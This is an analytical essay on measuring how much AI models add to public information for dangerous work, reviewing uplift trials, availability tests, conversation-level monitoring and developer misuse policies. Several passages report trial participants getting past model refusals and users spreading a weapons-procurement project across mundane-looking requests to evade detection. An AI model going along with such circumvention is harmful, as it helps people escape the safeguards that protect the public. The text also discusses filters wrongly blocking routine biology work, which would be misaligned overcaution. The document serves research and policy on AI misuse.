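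The developer of a hosted model can keep some of this protection by refusing requests, monitoring use and banning users, but it loses that option once people can download the model and run it themselves. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 downloadable models on the 107 text-only questions of a revised VCT. Experts scored 21.1 per cent, while the company's own model, Beam, scored 52 per cent and the best model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4 per cent. Reflection AI points out that the test doesn't measure a model's willingness to give harmful help, or whether the help improves anyone's results. Still, someone who downloads one of these models can ask it for advice without anyone else seeing the conversation.

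A developer can find an old forum thread about a dry spark plug like any other public page, but a new answer depends on a stranger deciding to write one. A motorcycle owner who asks for help is almost certain to get an answer, while someone who openly describes a weapon has almost no chance of getting one. A developer who includes strangers' help in the baseline should therefore estimate how likely strangers are to help this person with this problem, rather than assume that help is available because a forum exists.

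Someone with a dangerous project could hide its purpose, which weakens the contrast. The VCT covers methods that honest researchers use every day, so a question about one failed step can look ordinary, and a helpful stranger might answer it. But a good diagnosis needs details, and a person who asks for help after each of ten failed attempts has to supply them every time while keeping the same cover story. Leaving details out protects the story but makes the diagnosis worse. This dilemma can also help a model's developer, but only if a person or an automated system is checking the conversation as it grows.

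Forum threads also stay online after the problem is solved. The next owner with a dry plug can find the answer by searching, which is one reason so much troubleshooting advice is public. When an owner asks a chatbot instead, the solution stays in her account. If most people did this, there would be less advice online for the next person, and the measured uplift from AI would grow even if the models stayed the same.

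## What trials comparing AI with the open internet have found

To measure how much an AI model adds to the internet, a researcher could recruit 200 owners whose motorcycles won't start, give half of them internet access and the other half internet access plus an AI model, and count the working engines in each group after a month.

Trials comparing AI with the open internet test how much AI adds to public information. Ordinary people search for the information, so developers don't have to guess what they would have found. If participants are randomly assigned to get the AI or not, the two groups should be about equally skilled and patient, and the difference between their results estimates the uplift $U$ with the internet as the baseline.

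The groups will also differ a little by luck. Researchers work out the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one they saw. By convention, they call the gap statistically significant if this probability, the p-value, is below 0.05. A gap that isn't significant may still be real, because a trial can easily miss a large effect if only a few people take part or hardly anyone succeeds.

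### The first trials

The RAND planning exercise that Kapoor and colleagues cited was one of the earliest of these trials. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), teams of three researchers played attackers in invented scenarios, one of them about a doomsday cult. Each of the 12 main teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two AI models from the summer of 2023. Experts in biology and security scored every plan for feasibility from 1 to 9. The researchers combined the biological and operational scores with a geometric mean, which lowers the result for a plan that is weak in one area. A plan with 8 for biology and 2 for operations gets 4, instead of the 5 an ordinary average would give.

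The teams with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average than the internet-only teams, with a p-value of 0.64, and the experts found none of the plans satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that AI models at the time could not help people plan a biological attack. But twelve teams are too few to settle much. The published scores imply a 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, from about 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better. The internet-only teams averaged 3.5, so a gain of 0.8 would have been substantial.

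One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to Google. The other refused less often, but it answered in small pieces that users then had to check. The exercise therefore measured how much the models helped with their refusals in place, which may have been much less than they could have helped without them.

Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had AI. Two extra teams with little experience of biology or AI models came last and third from last, although both had a model. Another extra team, made up of people skilled at getting round AI models' refusals, scored highest. But Mouton and colleagues attributed its success on the biology mainly to careful reading of academic papers. The scoring process also favoured this team, because only four experts scored its plan and they skipped the discussion that had lowered every other team's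 score.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger trial. Fifty biologists with doctorates and fifty students each did five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and half also had GPT-4. Graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which participants had GPT-4. GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students.

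OpenAI reported that these gains were not statistically significant, but that result depends on how many comparisons it made. It compared the groups on several measures for each task, and because enough comparisons will produce some differences by chance, it applied a correction that requires stronger evidence for each one. According to a footnote, the accuracy gain would have been significant if OpenAI had tested total accuracy alone. OpenAI also argued that these conventions guard against false alarms, whereas in a warning system a missed danger can be much worse. That is a good reason not to treat "not significant" as "safe", but it doesn't settle how large a gain should cause concern, and OpenAI said it didn't know.

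The trial can't show how much of the experts' larger gain came from their training and how much came from using a model that didn't refuse. OpenAI gave the experts a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals.

People with GPT-4 visited fewer web pages but were no faster, taking roughly 20 to 30 minutes per task with or without the model. This counts against the idea that AI mainly saves searching time, at least for tasks that short. OpenAI also found that step-by-step methods and troubleshooting tips for biological threats were easier to find online than it had expected, and thought a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely to hold people back. Less than four months later, it wrote the availability clause into its first Model Spec.

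Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials with a very different result. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using basic internet resources either alone or with a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans. People using Claude 4 models, particularly Opus 4, scored much higher than the internet-only group and made substantially fewer critical mistakes. The results contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had only 8 to 10 people, so one or two unusually able participants could have shifted an average noticeably.

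Anthropic attributes the difference between its result and RAND's to improvements in models between 2023 and 2025, which probably explain a large part of it. But RAND's teams had models that refused and Anthropic's participants had one that didn't, so the two trials would probably have given different results even with the same underlying model.

In 2024, Anthropic also ran a small laboratory trial in which eight people followed basic biology protocols with or without Claude. Anthropic saw no benefit from Claude, partly because the internet-only participants did surprisingly well. The company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people think, though the protocols may have been too easy to show a difference. It then helped pay for a much larger laboratory trial.

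### Novices at a computer

The two most informative trials so far were published in February 2026. In one, Zhang and colleagues from Scale AI (a testing and data company), SecureBio and several universities had 57 participants work on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The participants described themselves as having little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Those in the AI condition could use several leading models from the first half of 2025.

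With AI, the novices were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This is a ratio of odds, where the odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The internet-only novices were right about 5 per cent of the time. Multiplying their odds by 4.16 gives

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 4.16 \approx 0.22, \qquad \frac{0.22}{1 + 0.22} \approx 0.18$$

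The novices with AI were right about three and a half times as often as those without it, but still only about 18 per cent of the time.

The 47 participants with a scientific background and programming skills were each randomly assigned to one condition and usually did a single long task. Most of the data came from the other ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, who did the multiple-choice and written problems over two months and switched between having AI and not having it. Switching controls for differences in ability because it compares each person with herself. But she may learn something in an AI session that helps her in the next one without it, which would shrink the measured gap. All participants also knew when they had AI, which may have changed how hard they tried.

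Models working alone often beat novices using them. On one test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49 per cent and the novices with AI scored 25 per cent. On LAB-Bench, the figures were 61 and 42 per cent. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of difficult questions, the novices did better than any single model, though a few of them had come across questions from the test published in full online.

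How the novices used the models may partly explain their shortfall. Most tried to check the models' answers, and about half were unsure which to believe when models disagreed. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, but deferring helps only where the model is usually better than the person, and novices have trouble telling when it is. Participants who said they were completely certain were right about 45 per cent of the time with AI and 35 per cent without it, so they were far too confident in both cases, though somewhat less so with AI.

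Ordinary refusals did little to stop participants with AI. Zhang and colleagues report that about 90 per cent of them gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards.

### Eight weeks at the bench

The other trial, by Hong and colleagues, tested 153 novices in a fully equipped laboratory. They were mostly undergraduates, half from biology-related subjects, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. Each had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which used harmless materials but resembled the steps of making a virus. The researchers set only the goals, so participants had to find or write their own procedures, choose their own materials and work out what had gone wrong. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

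Of the 153 participants, 76 could use only the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The judges didn't know which group had produced each sample.

Only 4 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and 5 without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks, which was the main measure. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.759). The clearest difference was in cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing in dishes. In that task, 68.8 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without it. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), but it was significant when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly every session. The group with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

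Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they added after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that novices with AI would succeed at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as often as those without. The 95 per cent range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI making novices anywhere from about a quarter less successful to more than twice as successful.

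The researchers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet-only group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and had sized the trial to detect that gap. They calculated afterwards that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The headline result is therefore weak evidence that AI adds nothing, but better evidence against a very large effect, such as making most novices competent virologists in a summer.

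Counting who finishes is also a crude measure when almost nobody does. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. People with AI started more often and got further before they got stuck. With a year instead of eight weeks, someone with AI might succeed, or might reach the same obstacle a little earlier.

More than half of the novices who had only the internet learned to culture cells. The researchers had thought this would be hard without a teacher, because people usually learn from a mentor how to keep a culture sterile and judge by eye whether cells are healthy. The result supports the view that determined people can manage with public material, and it is evidence against the view that a lack of practical skill always stops them.

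### Why the two results differ

One explanation is that answering questions is different from doing the work. Based on the same two studies, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. This is consistent with the argument about tacit knowledge and with the laboratory novices' preference for YouTube over any single AI model.

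The web also covered the two sets of tasks unequally. Many tutorials and videos teach cell culture, so the internet-only group in the laboratory trial started from a high baseline. The computer-based study used many questions, such as those in the Virology Capabilities Test, that people had already failed to answer by searching. If AI adds most where public help is thin, this difference alone would produce a large uplift in the computer-based study and a small one in the laboratory, regardless of the hands-on work. The laboratory trial's DNA-assembly task suggests that AI must also be accurate to help where public information is thin. The task depended on specific sequences that no tutorial covered, so AI had room to help, but the models often got sequences and reagents wrong, and the AI group was no more likely to request the correct materials or to finish.

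Statistically, the two results are closer than they look. The computer study's 4.16 is a ratio of odds, while the laboratory trial's 1.4 is a ratio of success rates. As a ratio of success rates, the lowest plausible effect in the computer study is a bit under 2.5, just inside the laboratory trial's upper limit of 2.62. The tasks were too different to expect one number for both, but readers don't have to choose between "AI quadruples what novices can do" and "AI does nothing".

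Both studies used much the same models from mid-2025, so the models' age can't explain the difference. It does limit what can be concluded from either study about 2026. Newer models do better on the protocol and troubleshooting tests that researchers use to compare them, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case.

The participants were also not good at using AI. In the laboratory, everyone had four hours of training before being randomly assigned to a group, and those with AI sent an average of 23 messages a day. But 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, even though a picture of a dish of cells might have given a model more information than a novice's description. Heavy users did no better at cell culture than light users. As the weeks passed, the AI group came to think the models had helped them less, while the internet-only group became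 more convinced that AI would have helped them. People with years of experience using AI might get far more from the same model, and a growing share of people have that experience.

### What the internet-only groups were allowed

The researchers in each of these trials had to decide what counted as "the internet", and the choice affects the result. Hong and colleagues let the internet-only group use search engines, textbooks, scientific papers and videos. Participants could read discussion forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging. A novice whose cells kept dying could therefore search for descriptions of the same problem, but couldn't ask anyone about hers.

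The trial probably overstates the uplift for an honest amateur, who would have asked for help on a forum, where a stranger might have solved her problem. A read-only forum is more realistic for someone making a weapon, who has to hide his purpose from strangers. The right baseline depends on which of these people the researchers want the trial to represent.

In other respects, conditions were favorable even without AI. Participants had a working, fully stocked laboratory, so the trial left out the difficulty of setting one up, as the researchers acknowledge. Participants were also paid by the hour, which gave them less reason to give up than a person working alone and in secret. Both groups had these advantages, so the trial can't show whether AI would have helped someone get a laboratory.

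The baseline also depends on how much time participants have. Those in OpenAI's trial had at most five hours, those in Anthropic's had two days, and RAND's teams had seven weeks. A short trial can overstate the uplift from AI if the internet-only group could have found everything with more time, as defenders of the availability test say a determined person would. It can also understate the uplift if the help builds up over weeks of failures and corrections.

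RAND's teams could use only sources in English, and couldn't use printed books or the dark web. A real attacker could use a library, so the trial's baseline left out some public information. This baseline favours the AI, but the trial still found no advantage for it.

All of these baselines exclude AI, and keeping it out takes more effort every year. Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries that search engines now show above their results, and Zhang and colleagues told participants to use a search setting that hides them. The internet-only groups therefore represent people searching the web as it was a few years ago.

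### A trial with a 2026 model

Anthropic has since run a virology trial with Claude Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models. *RSP Evaluations*, an outsider's notes on the company's published safety evaluations, gives some of the figures. People using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes, while people using an earlier model, Opus 4.6, made 6.6. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for what the notes call "agentic Mythos Preview". That label may refer to the model working alone, in which case it again did best without a person.

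These figures are second-hand, and the number of participants is missing from the notes. They fit the report in Hindustan Times that experts using Anthropic's models wrote better virology protocols that still contained critical errors. An average of 4.3 critical mistakes is a large improvement on 6.6, but still far too many for an experiment to work. The trial is unusual because it compared people who used one AI model with people who used another, the comparison a developer needs to estimate what a new release adds.

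### Which kinds of help the trials could detect

A trial can detect a kind of help only if its tasks give people a use for it. The five main trials differ a good deal in the kinds of help their tasks give people a use for.

| Trial | Aggregation | Synthesis | Filtering | Tailoring | Troubleshooting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| OpenAI | yes | within one stage | yes | little | no |
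| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | unclear | no |
| Zhang and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | little | failures described by experts |
| Hong and colleagues | yes | within one task | yes | partly | yes |

RAND's teams had to fit their plans to the aims and resources in a scenario, which rewarded tailoring. OpenAI gave everyone the same tasks and made each stage about a different organism so that nobody would learn the whole process. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant the trial couldn't detect whether AI helped people join the stages together. Nobody built anything in the planning trials, so only the laboratory trial let people troubleshoot failures by asking again about their own results.

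None of the designs separates the five kinds of help, because the AI group got all of them at once and the researchers measured only the total effect. Gains and losses can also offset each other within that total. In the laboratory trial, the AI group requested its first materials sooner, which suggests help with collecting information, but wrong sequences from the models may have used up the time saved. Zhang and colleagues found signs in their participants' answers that a major error had been corrected more often with AI, by about 37 percentage points. That would point to filtering, but another AI model classified the answers, and the confidence interval runs from 6 to 67 points.

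A third group, alongside the internet-only and AI groups, would make it easier to separate these two kinds of help. Some of the 200 motorcycle owners could get a correct, complete manual for their own model and no AI. If they did as well as the owners with AI, most of the AI's help would have been in finding, ordering and checking published facts. If the AI group did better, the difference would have come from tailoring and troubleshooting.

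Zhang and colleagues came close to running this experiment. On one of their eight problem sets, a long virology design task, they gave every participant the key published paper. Novices with only the internet scored 58 per cent and those with AI scored 53 per cent. It was the only set on which AI gave no advantage. The researchers suspect that the paper changed the task from searching to reading, leaving less for AI to add. If so, much of AI's help on the other sets may have been in leading people to the right source. But the models didn't have the paper, some of them refused to answer, and the researchers had accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions, so the result is only suggestive.

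A proper laboratory trial would be expensive. If 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group succeed, a trial needs about 440 people in each group, by the usual formula, to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial with three groups would need more than 1,300 novices, each working for eight weeks, and still could not separate the effects of tailoring and troubleshooting.

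## Whether to judge availability by the fact, the answer or the conversation

A developer can't test every answer on hundreds of novices, so in practice it has to judge the text and decide how much of it to judge at once. OpenAI's first Model Spec allowed "information" that was easy to find online. Information could mean one number, a page of instructions, or everything a person learned from a month of questions. Two developers who agree about what is public can therefore reach opposite results if they judge different amounts of text.

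### The motorcycle at three sizes

The smallest unit is a single fact. A program could split each of the model's answers into separate claims and search for a page that states each one. Nearly everything the model told the motorcycle owner passes this test, from the valve clearance to the meaning of a dry spark plug. The one likely exception is the fuel-level setting it inferred from the motorcycle's sister model. Checking facts takes little work, and the developer can prove each result by pointing to a page. OpenAI relied on roughly this test after the Florida shooting, when it said that people could find the information across public sources.

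The result is less clear for a whole answer, such as the service sheet with its twelve figures. Finding a page for each line doesn't settle whether the sheet is public. Someone who knows motorcycles would have to compare it with the best single document on the web, or with what an owner of ordinary skill could put together in a given time. The sheet passes if "public" means that each figure is public, but fails if it means that the sheet itself is. If it means that an owner of ordinary skill could have made the sheet, the result depends on how much time the checker allows for searching. A month would probably be enough, but a weekend might not be.

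The owner's conversation with the model might run to sixty messages over three weeks, covering the contact points, the snapped bolt and the blocked passage in the carburettor. Like any troubleshooting exchange, it has no published counterpart. A checker might find a forum thread in which another owner also had a dry plug, but that thread is about a different engine, so the checker would be judging how similar the two exchanges are, not whether hers was available. Splitting the conversation into facts would only repeat the first check, and the checker would again find nearly all of them public.

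The test therefore doesn't make sense for the conversation as a whole. Someone who knows about motorcycles and how beginners fail can still read it and estimate how far the owner would have got without the model, but that is an estimate of uplift rather than availability.

The table lists the kinds of help a checker could notice at each size. A checker who notices help still doesn't know how much it added.

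| Kind of help | One fact | One answer | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | No, because each item has its own source | Yes, if the items arrive together | Yes, even if the user asks for one item at a time |
| Synthesis | Only if the conclusion is a new fact | Yes, if the whole plan is in the answer | Yes, even if the plan grows over many replies |
| Filtering | No, because a search finds both the right and the wrong version | Only if the checker knows which version is right | Only if the checker knows which version is right |
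| Tailoring | No | Partly, because the answer may not mention her circumstances | Yes, if she has described them |
| Troubleshooting | No | Rarely, because one reply looks like a line from a chart | Yes, if she has reported her results |

Judging availability by the answer or the conversation, rather than by the fact, makes most kinds of help easier to see, but it is much less useful for assessing filtering. A reviewer who reads all sixty messages can see that the model chose between two torque figures but still not know which figure was correct.

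### How small losses add up in database privacy

Statisticians have a precise version of the same problem when an organisation wants to publish totals from private records without revealing anything about one person. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives the example of an employer that pays for health benefits and can see how many of its employees are receiving pre-natal care. A single total seems harmless because it isn't about anyone in particular, but if the total goes up on the day a new employee starts, the employer can combine the old and new totals with her start date and guess that she is pregnant.

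Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on this kind of leak. Before publishing each total, the organisation adds enough random error that the published number would be almost equally likely whether or not this employee was pregnant. The probability of any particular published number can differ between the two cases by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is a number that sets how strict the limit is. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) gives 0.1 as a typical value, which allows a factor of about 1.11.

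If the organisation publishes several totals, each with its own independent error, the factors multiply. For $k$ answers the combined factor is at most

$$e^{\varepsilon_1} \times e^{\varepsilon_2} \times \dots \times e^{\varepsilon_k} = e^{\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_k}$$

The epsilons therefore add up, which statisticians call basic composition. Suppose the employer starts out thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that the employee is pregnant, and every answer has an epsilon of 0.1. One answer can raise that estimate to 5.5 per cent at most. Twenty answers have a total epsilon of 2 and can raise it to 28 per cent, and fifty can raise it to 89 per cent. Even a strict limit on each answer caps the total only if the organisation also limits the number of answers.

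These are worst cases. In Steinke's analysis of one common kind of random error, the full loss occurs only if the error is positive in every answer. With twenty answers, the chance of that is about one in a million. Statisticians use this to prove tighter limits that hold except with a tiny probability. If the organisation accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the limit fails, one of the formulas in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* gives a total epsilon of about 27 for a thousand answers at 0.1 each, compared with 100 by simple addition. The total still grows with more answers, but more slowly.

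The organisation sets a privacy budget, a fixed total epsilon that it divides among all the answers it expects to give. If the budget is 1 and it expects twenty questions, each answer gets 0.05. Once the budget runs out, the organisation has to stop answering to keep its promise. An AI developer could imagine setting a similar limit on the hazardous help each user gets.

### Where the parallel breaks

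The main obstacle is that hazard has no agreed unit. The US standards agency NIST describes differential privacy as a technology that "quantifies privacy risk". No comparable single scale exists for measuring the hazard of a corrected torque figure, an ordered plan and a diagnosis. Uplift comes closest, but only a trial can measure it.

Uplift also doesn't add up in the way epsilon does. Suppose the motorcycle has two faults, one in the ignition and one in the carburettor, and the owner can fix neither alone. If the model helps only with the ignition, the engine still won't start, so the uplift is zero. If it helps only with the carburettor, the uplift is again zero. If it helps with both, she might have a 90 per cent chance of riding the motorcycle that weekend. With differential privacy, the total loss is never more than the sum of the separate losses. With practical help, the total can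 be large when every separate part is zero, so even a very strict limit on each answer may not limit the whole. (Quist's argument against classifying collections of unclassified facts ran into the same difficulty.)

Another difference is that people can move between accounts and services. According to Steinke, organisations that hold data about the same people don't need to coordinate if each uses differential privacy, because the combined privacy loss is still limited. AI developers don't have that assurance, because each developer's records cover only what a person asked its own service, and she may already have got the rest of the answer from a competitor.

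Finally, random error is an acceptable way to protect privacy because a total that is off by ten can still be useful to someone planning a budget. However, a slightly wrong valve clearance can damage an engine, and an AI developer that deliberately added errors to its model's answers would mislead thousands of honest users. The developer can have the model leave out detail instead, but a user can ask for that detail in the next message, and the developer is then judging answers one at a time again.

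The mathematics therefore supports only the conclusion that approving every part doesn't amount to approving the whole. A developer can't use it to calculate how dangerous the whole is.

### Requests that looked ordinary

Reviewing messages one at a time misses work spread over many of them. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes a user in Russia who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. The user had Claude look for suppliers, help with price enquiries and draft tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses, such as magnetometers and oxygen systems for aircrew. Anthropic thinks the customers were probably in the Russian government and defence industry. It wrote that such work is hard to detect because the requests seemed "individually mundane".

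Almost all of this help would have passed a public-availability test, because suppliers advertise and the format of a tender document is public. Much of it was also clerical. The user's system collected prices and links for roughly 40 items per tender, which Anthropic says would otherwise have taken a procurement clerk extensive manual work. A design bureau can presumably hire a clerk, so the AI may mostly have made the work faster.

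The case is weaker evidence for judging whole conversations than it first appears. The user also had Claude write briefings for a director, and these openly described the aim as evading European trade controls, so anyone who read just one would have learned the purpose. The case does show that most of the practical help came in messages that didn't reveal what it was for. Anthropic doesn't say what first drew its attention to the account, which had also broken its rules on where people may use Claude, so nobody outside the company can tell whether reading the whole conversation exposed the user.

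Even a complete record of a conversation may not reveal what the work is for. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive science. Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected in 1992, described scientists who learned the real aim only after a promotion into an inner circle. If one of them had discussed his work with a chatbot before that promotion, a reviewer could have read every message without finding any sign of a weapon, because the scientist didn't know about it.

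### The case against judging conversations

The most obvious drawback of judging by the conversation is the loss of privacy. An organisation can keep a privacy budget with only a running total of numbers, but to judge a conversation, a person or program has to read it, including anything the user wrote about her health or marriage. The "red-line principles" in OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec include, without ranking them, a commitment to safeguard people's privacy in their interactions with AI and a promise that the company's models should never be used to create weapons of mass destruction.

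One reply is that a developer can reserve close reading for cases where a smaller sign of trouble has already appeared. Anthropic describes a case in which an automated filter blocked a single request for help with a grant application about altering a virus. The application came from apparently civilian researchers but placed the work at a military research institute. Anthropic opened a wider investigation because of both the content and the institution. This approach spares most users from close reading, but it can't detect a project in which no single message looks alarming, and such projects were the reason for judging whole conversations.

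Judging whole conversations is also difficult because dangerous projects are rare. In an invented example, ten conversations in a million are part of a dangerous project. A program that reads whole conversations catches nine of them and wrongly flags one innocent conversation in a thousand. It flags about 1,009 conversations in total, and fewer than one in a hundred of those is dangerous. Refusing to help everyone flagged would be unfair, so a person has to read about a thousand private conversations to find the nine dangerous ones.

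Anthropic recently reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for misuse. This suggests that even a search that starts from suspicion will find mostly harmless work. A review of all users would presumably find a much larger share of it.

Long projects are at particular risk because errors build up with length. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one innocent message in a thousand, and one flag is enough to stop a conversation. An honest user who sends ten messages has a 1 per cent chance of being stopped. A restorer who sends 300 over a year has a 26 per cent chance, although she has done nothing different except continue. (This treats the errors as independent, which exaggerates the effect for most users and understates it for someone whose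 hobby involves solvents and fuel.)

A better reviewer would weigh all the messages together, since context can reduce suspicion as well as raise it, and 299 ordinary questions about a motorcycle would count in her favour. The filters that blocked routine biology tasks in Wintermute and colleagues' study might have allowed many of them if they had assessed a whole conversation. But the researchers gave the models separate tasks, not long conversations, so they didn't test this.

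Judging the whole conversation also requires access to all of it. According to OpenAI's 2025 Spec, when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process in full, the system cuts it down, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know what was removed. A model that judged a three-month project from inside the conversation might therefore miss the first month. To prevent this, the developer would need a separate system that kept the full record for as long as the project lasted.

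Developers sometimes judge more than a single conversation. Anthropic says that when it disrupts a weapons project, it bans every account it can link to the people responsible. It linked nine accounts to a group in Russia that was building software for a swarm of attack drones, and eight of the nine had been used only for ordinary freelance work. Few people would object to that ban, but applying the same policy on weaker suspicion would cut off a person's innocent work along with whatever had looked wrong.

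Judging the whole conversation would also make it harder for users to know where the limits are. If the rule is that a model may repeat any public fact, a user can look up the fact and see whether a refusal was a mistake. If the developer judges the whole conversation, the model might refuse her fortieth question but answer the same question from her neighbour immediately, and she can't tell which of her earlier messages counted against her. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI argues for explicit rules partly because they reduce "variation across similar prompts" and make a model's behaviour easier for users to understand, and judging whole conversations would tend to do the opposite.

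A developer could partly solve this problem by publishing the few subjects on which it reviews whole conversations, such as dangerous pathogens, and by having the model tell users when a refusal depends on earlier messages. People already accept a similar rule from pharmacists, who will sell one packet of painkillers but not ten. Limiting the review to a few subjects would also limit the loss of privacy, and the possible harm on those subjects is large enough to justify some wrongly refused requests. The exact threshold would still be vague, and probably should be, since publishing it would most help people trying to get around it.

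### How developers weigh context

OpenAI's 2025 Spec applies its ban on detailed steps mainly to the answer, but under its rule on illicit intent the assistant considers anything the user has said in the conversation. If the intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the assistant should normally assume the best and help. It must never ask about a user's intent to decide whether to refuse. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the volume of a spherical bomb, and the assistant violates the Spec by asking whether the user means to build one.

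Under these rules, one revealing sentence can change the model's response, but a gradual build-up of innocent-looking questions probably won't. OpenAI leaves some of the work of catching such build-ups to systems outside the model. On restricted material that users paste in, it says that it may block requests or monitor for unusual activity, and that the model often lacks the context to judge for itself. But in 2026, OpenAI listed "tracking intent over time" among the skills that will matter more as AI systems become more autonomous.

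OpenAI's release notes for October 2025 describe a system that passes sensitive parts of a conversation, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a different kind of model while the user is still talking. A developer can therefore watch for a change within a conversation and respond to it. Distress is easier to detect than a hidden project, though, because a distressed person usually isn't trying to conceal it.

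Anthropic puts more weight on investigations after the fact. For its study of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity, it used automated safeguards and human investigators to identify the accounts, then wrote a summary of each one. In its September report, Anthropic argued that capable users can hide their intent in exchanges that look beneficial, but that these exchanges can give clear warning signs when analysed together and in context. Anthropic is describing its own work, and it reports only the cases it found.

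Anthropic concluded in the report that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical fields with both good and bad uses, so an automatic filter can't allow all the benefits and also prevent the harm. It now thinks the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. The developer would then judge the person before she asks anything, and a vetted virologist could get an answer that the same model refuses to give a stranger.

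## Rules that measure added help instead of availability

A developer can vet only a small share of its users, so it needs a rule for what help its model gives everyone else. Developers already use versions of four rules that don't depend on whether an answer's content is public. These rules limit the detail in an answer, compare AI help with the tools of an earlier year, set thresholds for what a whole model can do, or are stricter when the potential harm is greater.

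### Limiting the detail

A detail limit restricts content by its form, regardless of its source. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, for example, keeps step-by-step instructions, calculations and strategic insights out of answers on dangerous subjects, even if all of them are in a library. A developer can apply most of this rule by reading the answer, without searching for anything or guessing what the user has at home.

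The limit catches most synthesis, because the result is usually an ordered list of steps. It also catches tailoring and troubleshooting when the model replies with instructions, but not when the useful part is a single sentence. Aggregation often gets through, because a collection of facts may contain no steps. For example, much of the handbook on US naval forces consisted of names, identifiers and websites.

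Strategic insights are harder to spot than steps and quantities. The security lapse that a chatbot pointed out to Relman would have fitted in one sentence, and a reviewer might have needed his expertise to see why it mattered. To apply that part of the rule, the developer still needs an expert to judge how much the answer adds.

A detail limit also blocks some material that is public. OpenAI allows no "good cause" exception, so the assistant should not supply new restricted material even for research that seems legitimate. A teacher who asks for a restricted procedure from a standard textbook won't get it from the model. But if she has the book, she can paste in the page and ask for a summary, because OpenAI lets the assistant transform text that the user already has.

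Together, the limit and the exception partly repair the availability test. The developer doesn't have to guess whether a user could easily have found the text, because the user shows that she has it by pasting it in. But honest users still have to do the searching, and a translation can be real help to someone who couldn't read the original.

OpenAI restricts one kind of political help directly. Its assistant may give general arguments for a political candidate but must not tailor political persuasion to a particular person. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user with young daughters asks the assistant to change his mind about a candidate, and it offers only general arguments and neutral information. OpenAI explains that otherwise anyone could get round the rule by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate. The rule applies whether or not the arguments are public, but its usefulness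 depends on how much tailoring adds. Personalisation made little difference in the large British study of political persuasion, so the rule probably prevents little persuasion, though OpenAI may have other reasons for it.

### Comparing with the tools of 2021

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on which model capabilities require special safeguards. It rates a model High in biology and chemistry if the model gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". This baseline includes search engines and libraries but not ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022, or the chatbots that followed.

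Fixing the baseline year stops the baseline from rising as AI improves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 5 per cent chance of success using the tools of 2021, and each new model adds 2 percentage points. A developer that compares each model with the previous one, and acts only on gains above 5 points, will never act, although after ten releases the novice's chance is 25 per cent. If the developer compares each model with the 2021 tools instead, the third release exceeds the threshold, with a gain of 6 points.

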